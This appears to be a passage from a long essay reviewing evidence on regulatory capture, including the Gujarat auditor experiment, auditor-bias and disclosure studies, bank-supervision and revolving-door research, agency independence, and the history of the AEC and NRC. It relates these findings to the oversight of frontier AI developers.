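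The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random 233 of them moved to a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
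3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the researchers back-checked some plants under the old system without warning their auditors. The legal limit for dust and soot from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants as just inside this limit (75% to 100% of it) and 7% as over it. The back-checks found 19% just inside and 59% over. Across all the pollutants, auditors wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have cut their emissions for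 the day. But emissions vary too much for this to explain why so many readings fell just below the limit.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still put 39% of dust readings just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at one in the old system, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

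About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' pollution themselves. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping these would reduce the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, but the researchers had good reasons to think the readings were genuine. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

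The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little from an honest report.

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The bonus for accuracy began a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported at these plants then rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but all the plants got it at the same time, so another change that year could have contributed. Duflo and colleagues thought that the parts depended on one another. Without checks, auditors would just keep higher pay or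 pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks alone would do little if plants could still reward a lenient auditor with more work.

The package resembles the remedy in Laffont and Tirole's model, in which a reward for honest reporting outweighs what the firm can offer. It worked even though the highest and lowest rates differed by only about $350 per audit. But the plants were also small, each with less than about $2 million in capital investment, so they had much less to gain from a false report than a frontier AI developer might. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

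In Gujarat, the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money for the central fund, and the regulator wanted accurate readings. A government that controlled the assignments could more easily protect a favoured plant or punish a critic. The reform addresses capture by industry, and its success there gives no reason to expect it to prevent political capture.

### More visits from government inspectors

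In a companion experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested whether the regulator's own inspectors would achieve more if they visited plants more often. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. The plants' compliance improved only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues' 2014 working paper on this experiment reported that inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit these plants and to cite them for violations. However, the inspectors were no more likely to find extreme polluters, which emitted five times the legal limit. The programme would have looked successful if judged only by the number of inspections and citations.

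Duflo and colleagues attribute this result to poor targeting of the random visits, because inspectors already had some idea of where to look. They estimate that half the plants normally got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. They also estimate that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This last figure comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

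These results weaken the case for preventing capture by limiting inspectors' discretion. Discretion lets an inspector pursue the worst polluter or leave a friend alone, and a random schedule prevents both. In Gujarat, inspectors seem to have used their discretion mainly to go after dirty plants, which is evidence against strong capture of that agency. They could have used it better if the regulator had known more about how much each plant polluted. Randomly assigning auditors to plants helped, but randomly choosing which plants to inspect did little.

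### Bias that people do not notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that conflicts of interest often work more subtly than deliberate lying, such as an auditor inventing a reading. They describe a "moral seduction" in which professionals do not notice how compromised they have become. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) looked for such bias in three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

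The first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly resolve. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time.

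When the auditors had to supply their own figures, those working for the company again favoured it. Moore and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant (p = .081), but their test statistic implies a p-value of about .046, so at least one of the reported figures is wrong.

The effect on approvals was modest, but the conflict of interest was also weak, since nobody had a real client to please. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

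The second experiment put 112 people, mostly young adults from around two universities in Pittsburgh, into groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients on the price, then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value eight professors had given the company. Even so, sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by only $0.13 million.

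The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a flat fee, others a share of their client's gains or the chance of more work from the client. This made no significant difference to the private estimates, and agents on a flat fee were biased too. But with only 56 agents, about nine for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In the third experiment, another 112 people did the same task. All the agents got a flat fee, and some chatted with their clients first while others never met them. The sellers' agents again gave much higher private estimates than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and chatting with the client made no clear difference. More than half the agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only a quarter were.

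These agents may have stuck to figures they did not believe in order to be consistent with their earlier advice, and $3 gave them little reason to reconsider. They also faced no punishment for a misleading report, whereas a real auditor might. Still, the experiments show that an incentive to be accurate does not always undo the effect of having worked for one side. The results are compatible with those from Gujarat, where the new system both rewarded accuracy and stopped the auditors from working for the plants.

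### Disclosing a conflict

A common response to a conflict of interest is to make people disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make advice worse. According to the trade-press article *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, they used 146 students and six jars of coins. Some students guessed how much money was in each jar after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely before suggesting a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

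Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict the experimenters disclosed suggested about $24. The students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were worse than those of students who didn't know.

Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. They expected their listeners to discount the advice and wanted to offset this, and they felt freer to mislead people who "had been warned". Later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), one of which used house prices instead of coins, supported both explanations. Listeners who know that an adviser has an interest still do not know how far it has distorted the advice.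 Cain adds that few patients can imagine a conflict affecting their own doctor, even if they accept that it affects doctors in general.

Other researchers have found that disclosure does less harm, or even helps, when advisers face sanctions or listeners get feedback. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. They may be right, but Cain is defending his own finding, and the original experiment was unrealistic too, because its advisers had no reputation to lose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers a reputation to protect in a similar task with coin jars. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

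A regulator that relies on a developer's account of its own model is much like the students who saw the jars from a distance. It knows the developer has an interest but may not know how much to discount the developer's claims. Unlike the students, it can ask for the data, run its own tests and punish false statements. Disclosing an official's own conflicts is most useful when it leads to someone else taking over the case. *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* quotes Moore as saying that "the real problems are the conflicts themselves" and that people should try harder to eliminate them.

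### Readings and judgments

In Gujarat, a second person could check an emissions reading by measuring the same chimney again, typically ten days later and with the same method. Another team can also repeat a test of what an AI model can do, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance that the model will cause a disaster this way. If one assessor puts that chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000, a year without a disaster gives almost no evidence about who was closer.

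A second assessor might still catch careless reasoning by reviewing the first one's judgment. But two assessors who trained at the same few companies may agree because they share assumptions. The Gujarat bonus rewarded honesty because the back-checks were close to the truth, whereas a bonus for agreement could make the two assessors' judgments worse, since each would do best by guessing what the other would say.

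A government could randomly assign auditors to AI developers and pay them from a central fund even if it could not check their findings. But the Gujarat researchers never tried these measures without back-checks and expected them to be weaker alone. Laboratory results offer slight encouragement. In the third experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents who never met their clients were biased by an average of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .11).

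The inspection experiment is also relevant to AI. A regulator that oversees only a few developers can inspect them all, so its discretion lies mostly in choosing which dangers to test for. A fixed list of tests would make favouritism harder but would stop a good tester from following up a suspicion. The regulator could instead let testers search freely, have a second team try to reproduce their findings, and leave the decision about acceptable risk to people who have never worked for the developer.

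## Statistical studies of regulators at work

In Gujarat, researchers randomly chose which plants got a new kind of auditor. Studies of regulators' ordinary decisions can seldom use random assignment. If one supervisor rates its banks more generously than another does, it may be more lenient, or its banks may be sounder. The more convincing studies use a legal rule or policy change that helps to separate these explanations.

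### One bank, two supervisors

American banks can choose a federal or a state charter. A state-chartered bank is supervised by its state's banking department and by either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under a 1994 law, the state and federal supervisors can take turns examining the bank, with 12 or 18 months between examinations, depending on the bank's size. The bank cannot choose to have the gentler examiner when it is in trouble, so a consistent gap between their ratings probably reflects a difference between the supervisors.

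*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare examinations from 1996 to 2010. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5, which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating therefore got worse at federal examinations and partly recovered at state ones. The gap was widest in the score for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

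Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital while a federal agency was in charge. Some of these figures began to change in the six months before the federal examiners were due, which suggests that banks were preparing for them. If so, the examiners' standards differed by more than their ratings did. Rezende and Wu caution that the changes in the accounts may reflect stricter reporting rather than a change in the banks' performance.

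The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials, objected to an early draft in a letter to the researchers (CSBS 2012). It said that state and federal examiners share their findings and often settle a rating together, so one cannot credit the rating to either agency alone. It also rejected the assumption that the harsher rating must be the right one. The association had its members' reputation to defend, though two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks, whose examiners the study portrayed favorably.

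The association's point about cooperation does little to weaken the finding, because examiners who agree on ratings would make the two agencies look more alike. The results also held when the researchers left out the larger banks that the agencies tend to examine jointly. It is harder to show that the federal examiners were right. Agarwal and colleagues found that more banks failed in states where the gap was wide, and that banks there had repaid less of the government's bailout money. A bank was also more likely to get into severe trouble later if federal examiners had rated it much more harshly than state examiners had. An increase of one standard deviation in that gap raised the likelihood by 40%.

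This is what one would expect if state examiners had let problems grow. But Agarwal and colleagues accept that they cannot prove leniency caused the failures. A collapse in local property prices could have made examiners lenient and caused banks to fail. Agarwal and colleagues also accept that the best number of troubled banks is not zero, since some risk-taking is useful.

Before the 1994 law, many banks faced both supervisors at every examination. When the supervisors began to take turns, these banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. The supervisors were apparently stricter when banks had to satisfy both each time, as Laffont's example of requiring two approvals would suggest.

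### Why state examiners were gentler

Agarwal and colleagues considered three reasons for the states' leniency. State supervisors might want to protect local jobs and lending, they might lack money and skilled staff, or the banks might have captured them.

Concern for the local economy was the best-supported explanation for the gap between state and federal examiners. The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 20% wider when house prices grew more slowly. Resources also mattered, since states that spent more of their budget on training or had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

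Agarwal and colleagues found no link between the leniency of a state's regulators and either the rate at which its officials were convicted of corruption or the strength of its integrity laws. States where more examiners later found jobs in finance were tougher. The first draft (2012) said that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states, but the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* finds no support for self-interest as an explanation, including the hope of a job in banking.

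Two problems with the measures weaken the finding of "no support." A state's conviction rate covers officials of every kind, so it is a poor guide to the conduct of its bank examiners. The study also used the share of examiners who moved into finance to measure both how skilled the examiners were and how much they might hope for a job from a bank. If skill makes examiners tougher and hope of a job makes them softer, that share can show only which effect is larger.

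A state supervisor who spares a bank to save local jobs may want nothing from the bank in return. Carpenter and Moss would call this industry capture only if the banks had worked to bring it about. But the state still has an interest in sparing the bank, because it would share the harm from a closure, while the federal deposit insurer would bear much of the cost of a delay. The leniency could also be political capture if governors or legislators pressed for it. Examiners were more lenient in states whose legislature had authority over the supervisor's funds, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

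### Future favours and displayed skill

An official who hopes for a job in industry can make himself attractive to employers in two ways. He can do favours for firms that might hire him, which would make him more lenient, or he can show how good he is at his work, which may make him tougher. Economists call the first idea the rent-seeking hypothesis and the second the human-capital hypothesis.

An official's average record cannot always show whether he is doing favours for future employers or trying to display his skill. He may be strict with nineteen firms and soft on the twentieth, which is about to hire him. Researchers need to compare how the same official treats likely employers and other firms. An official who does favours to get a job should favour mainly likely employers, and do so more when they have jobs to offer. An official who wants to display skill should do his best work where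 outsiders can see it, whichever firm is involved.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, came close to making this comparison at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners there decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Some later join the law firms that file applications. According to Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, the study covered more than 10,000 examiners and a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left for law firms.

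Patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other firms they might have joined. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2017) identified these firms by location in an earlier draft, *Effects of Regulatory Capture*. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions. The leniently granted patents were broader, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests that they were of lower quality.

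The extra grants to an examiner's eventual employer might mean only that the firm hired someone who had always honestly thought well of its applications. But that would not explain the extra grants to nearby firms he never joined, or why the effect grew when firms were recruiting. An examiner's wish to display skill does not explain this pattern well either. The study's evidence of harm is less certain, because citations are a rough guide to a patent's quality and do not measure how much a bad patent hurts other inventors or consumers.

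*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed the careers of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had pursued cases more aggressively. They tended to refer more cases to the Justice Department and name more chief executives as defendants, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). On the whole, this fits the idea that lawyers were showing prospective employers their skill, though the researchers also found some evidence of favours.

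These lawyers may have been tougher or had stronger cases. An ambitious lawyer could get the most promising cases, and a strong case makes it easier to charge the chief executive. The sample contains only cases that the SEC brought, so it would miss the most valuable favour, a decision not to sue. *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (Hayes, 2015) examines how the study measured the lawyers' incentives and the SEC's oversight. Michael Smallberg, who had studied the revolving door for a watchdog group, told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that he accepted the findings but doubted that any single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency.

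The results from the two agencies conflict less than they seem to, because the law firms that might hire their staff want different things. Firms that file patent applications want them approved, while firms that defend companies against the SEC get more work when the SEC is aggressive and want to hire people who know how such cases are won. The hope of a job can therefore make a patent examiner lenient and a prosecutor strict. Neither is disinterested, and a prosecutor building a reputation may be too harsh on a defendant with a good case. Someone who tests AI models and hopes to work for a developer has mixed incentives, since the developer wants its models approved but also wants staff who are good at finding flaws.

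*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses more than 35,000 online CVs of current and former bank regulators to compare movements between regulators and banks with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. If banks were giving jobs in return for leniency, one would expect more departures when enforcement was slack. The researchers prefer an explanation they call "regulatory schooling", in which officials learn the rules that banks must follow and banks pay for that knowledge.

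This is fairly weak evidence against favours. A wave of enforcement makes every bank want people who understand the rules, and that demand could hide a smaller number of corrupt bargains. The data do not show how any official treated the bank that hired him, and people who post a CV online may not be typical. Schooling also gives officials a personal interest in complicated rules, which make their knowledge more valuable.

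Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports from the same CVs that 88% of those who started in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest. Banning regulators from moving to banks would remove one motive for doing banks favours, but some of these people might then never join.

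### Ties from earlier jobs

An official's previous job can also be a source of influence. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* describes recent research by Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee on the SEC's reviews of companies' financial statements. They found that staff with ties from their previous careers were less likely to flag errors. One remedy suggested in the article is a cooling-off period for newly hired regulators, who would presumably stay away from such cases during that time. This is less drastic than refusing to hire from industry, but it is harder to apply in a field with only four or five important firms, where a new recruit may have to avoid a large part of the agency's work.

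Former regulators also sit on banks' boards. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2016), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, found that nearly one US bank in three had a director who had been a bank regulator or had advised one. These banks shifted more of their risk onto the public safety net, such as deposit insurance, than other banks did. Lim and colleagues think the connections biased the supervisors. They argue against two other explanations, that favours were exchanged and that the directors taught banks how to evade the rules. Their view supports Kwak's account of cultural capture. But banks choose their own directors, and a bank that intends to take risks has more reason than others to recruit a former regulator.

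Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive and looked for a risk of capture elsewhere in the agency. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) discusses concerns about the outlook of the SEC's division heads alongside the patent findings, and argues that whether the revolving door is desirable depends on the agency. That is a sensible reading of the studies so far. A legislature that wanted to restrict the jobs staff take after leaving an agency would need to ask who hires them and what those employers gain from the agency's decisions.

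### Who pays the supervisor

Many supervisors are funded by fees from the firms they oversee. In *Financial governance of banking supervision*, Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast studied 90 banking supervisors and found that central banks were more likely to use public money, while separate financial authorities were more likely to charge the banks.

In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, a working paper on US banks, Kisin and Manela (2014) concluded that supervisors were more lenient towards banks that paid them higher fees, and that these banks borrowed more and held riskier assets. Large banks pay more and also differ from small ones in many other ways, so the result depends on how well one can separate the effect of fees from the effect of size.

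In the rotation study, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 30% wider for banks one standard deviation larger. State banking departments are funded by fees that rise with a bank's assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for their examinations. State examiners may therefore have been protecting their income, as the Office of Thrift Supervision seemed to do. But large banks also employ more local people, are harder to understand, and can more easily switch to another supervisor. Agarwal and colleagues had no data on the fees, so they too could not tell which explanation was right.

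Rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They sold their ratings to investors until Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged borrowers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

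S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the agency could expect larger fees or the borrower was weaker. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have raised other ratings too. But the evidence comes from a single change in who paid S&P, and the higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, since S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, when its customers were investors.

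Having investors pay for ratings does not remove the conflict of interest either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold extra capital against bonds with poor ratings, so they benefit when a risky, high-yielding bond gets a good rating. The money in Gujarat's central fund, by contrast, came from sources with no stake in the readings.

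### Independence in law and in practice

Researchers usually measure an agency's formal independence by reading its statute. They record how long its head serves, who can dismiss her, who sets the budget and whether a minister can overturn the agency's decisions, then combine the answers into a score, often by averaging them. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* (2012), the political scientists Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop used a statistical model that gives more weight to the provisions that best distinguish independent agencies from dependent ones.

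Independence in practice is harder to observe. One common measure, which economists first used for central banks, is whether an agency's head loses her job soon after a new government takes office. Using evidence of this kind, Hanretty and Koop found in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) that agencies with stronger legal protection tended to have more independence in practice. The law seems at least to help heads keep their jobs. But a head may stay because the government cannot remove her or because she does what it wants, and the data don't distinguish between the two. The correlation could also arise because governments that respect the law are more likely to write strong protections.

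In "De facto independence after delegation" (2007), Martino Maggetti studied the independence of a smaller group of western European agencies from industry as well as from politicians. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. With fewer agencies, he could examine each more closely, but he could not estimate how much legal protection helps on average.

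Politicians can also respond to legal protection by appointing allies to the protected posts. In "The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies" (2016), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined more than 700 senior appointments to regulators in 16 western European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency had more formal independence. A government that cannot give an agency orders has a good reason to put an ally in charge, and protection from removal then keeps that ally there after the government leaves office. Party ties do not prove that an official decides cases for the party's benefit, but they make a long fixed term look less like a guarantee of neutrality.

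### Central banks

Central banks provide the best-known evidence that independence changes results. Politicians may want low interest rates before an election even if prices rise later, so economists expected lower inflation where central banks could resist this pressure. In "Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance" (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Average inflation was about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Countries with more independent banks did not have noticeably lower growth or higher unemployment.

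Sixteen countries is a small sample, and something else about them could explain the pattern. Adam Posen argued in "Declarations Are Not Enough" (1995) that countries have low inflation when their financial industry dislikes inflation and has the political strength to oppose it. The same industry supports an independent central bank, so independence and low inflation appear together even if independence does not cause low inflation. If Posen is right, some of the evidence for protecting officials from politicians shows the influence of an industry. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in "Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?" (1997) that independence explained little once they allowed for other differences, such as openness to trade and past inflation.

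A statute can also be a poor guide to how independent a central bank is in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in "Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" (1992) that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often governors lost their jobs was a better predictor of inflation. That may be partly because governments are more likely to dismiss a governor when inflation is already high. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined the results of dozens of studies in "Inflation and Central Bank Independence" (2010). They found that journals had favoured results showing an effect, but that a real effect remained after they corrected for this.

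The evidence therefore moderately supports the view that independence protects against one kind of political pressure. It is less informative about regulators of firms. A central bank sets an interest rate for the whole economy and can be judged by a monthly figure, while an agency that licenses products has no such figure. A company may also gain far more from a single licence than any one borrower gains from a lower interest rate.

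### Leniency, harm and rare decisions

Most of these researchers could count downgrades, patents or prosecutions much more easily than they could measure what the public gained or lost. A lenient decision may be a mistake, or it may spare a sound firm a pointless expense. Rezende and Wu (2013) came closer to measuring outcomes. The law requires more frequent examinations for banks above a certain size, and this threshold has changed over time, so they could compare similar banks on either side of it. More frequent examinations raised profits and reduced loan losses, whereas doubling inspections in Gujarat did little to improve compliance. But a bank's profits are not the same as the public interest, and the failures that cost taxpayers most are too rare to analyse this way.

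The rotation study provides little evidence about such failures because it covered banks rated 1 or 2 at their previous examination, and in 1996 the average one had assets of between about $95 million and $160 million. CSBS pointed out that federal agencies had never taken formal enforcement action against the largest banks that taxpayers later rescued, or even classed them as problem banks. Federal examiners could be strict with small banks in states such as Iowa while deferring to very large ones such as Citigroup.

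A regulator of frontier AI would decide a few large cases each year, and the cases would differ from one another. Suppose it approved eight of ten models from one developer and six of ten from a rival. Chance would often produce a gap that large, even if the models were equally safe and the regulator favoured neither company.

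## Case histories of agencies with conflicting missions

Statisticians have little data on an agency that makes only a few large decisions, but historians and official inquiries can examine how it made each one. Inquiries can often demand internal documents and question officials under oath, which may reveal why the officials acted as they did. Many of the most thorough inquiries concern agencies with a dual mandate.

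### The Atomic Energy Commission

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to make nuclear weapons, encourage companies to generate nuclear power, and protect the public from the dangers. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these duties proved incompatible in a single agency. Both historians worked for the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but they credit the AEC with twenty years of conscientious regulation.

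The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) needed private companies to build reactors, but few utilities wanted to take on such expensive, untested technology. The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC threatened to make the agency build reactors itself if private firms held back. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, said the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth.

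In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that there was not enough information to say the reactor could run there without danger to the public. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. When the governor of Michigan asked for the committee's report, the AEC refused.

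On 2 August the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". Officials seldom give such direct evidence that their duties conflict. The AEC wanted the reactor at least as much as the utilities did, however, so this is not evidence that the industry had captured it. The reactor eventually opened, and in 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

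Congress responded to the dispute in 1957 by establishing the expert committee in law and requiring it to publish its reports on licences. Congressional staff had also considered a separate safety agency, but thought it would struggle to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. The AEC tried to separate the two jobs internally by giving its regulators their own director in 1961 and moving them to a different site in 1963, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both.

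This arrangement did not protect safety research. In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90% of the cooling water flowed out through the break in the system without reaching the core. A real core was 144 inches long and had a different design, so the result was inconclusive. But the AEC had already diverted money from this kind of research to fast breeder reactors. It hid the results even from its congressional committee and hurried out interim rules, hoping to avoid a debate that might delay licences.

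Critics learned of the tests anyway, and the AEC had to hold 135 days of hearings. The final rules made small but important changes to the interim ones, so the AEC's technical judgment had not been wildly wrong. But it had behaved like the agency that hides evidence in Laffont and Tirole's model, and no firm had to bribe it to do so.

In 1971 James Schlesinger, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told nuclear companies to stop expecting the agency to fight their battles and said it would act as "a referee serving the public interest". Critics of nuclear power wanted to split the AEC because they thought it neglected safety, while after the Arab oil embargo President Nixon wanted a new agency that would issue licences faster. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC in October 1974. Weapons and promotion went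 to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy, and the regulation of civilian nuclear power went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work in January 1975 with rules and staff from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of one reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had connected the reports. Congress had changed the agency's duties, but a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the NRC had kept some of the AEC's promotional outlook and had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety.

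The NRC then tightened operator training and stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every plant. But it could still be reluctant to cost a company money, even though no law required it to promote nuclear power. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The NRC let the owner wait until February, and workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense.

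Since then, critics have increasingly accused the NRC of excessive caution. In 2024 Congress told it not to limit the use of nuclear power unnecessarily. President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), went further. It added "facilitating nuclear power" to the agency's mission and set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. It also required the NRC to decide on every new reactor within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations by November 2026.

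Trump argued that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, so it earns more when it works slowly. The Supreme Court accepted the same kind of argument about the Ohio mayor's $12, but Trump did not identify any review that staff had prolonged for the money. High construction costs also help to explain why companies have built so few reactors. Trump also argued that the NRC ignored the dangers of doing without nuclear power, such as pollution from other fuels. That is a reasonable complaint about a regulator that considers only one kind of risk. But a regulator can weigh a reactor's benefits without having a national target to meet, and the target gives it a reason to approve reactors.

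When Trump signed the order, White House officials said it would not remove any of the five commissioners, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. The next month he dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had spoken up for the agency's independence. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* describes this as the first dismissal of an NRC commissioner; the president's team said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the other commissioners almost certainly have no legal protection against being dismissed in the same way.

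ProPublica also obtained records of a meeting at which Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the Department of Energy, told colleagues to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". He had handed out hats from Valar Atomics, a reactor company, at the NRC's offices. Cohen may have been boasting, and his words do not prove that the NRC has obeyed in any particular case. But they suggest that a single policy can serve both the industry and the government of the day, because reactor companies want licences and the administration wants more electricity, partly for AI data centres.

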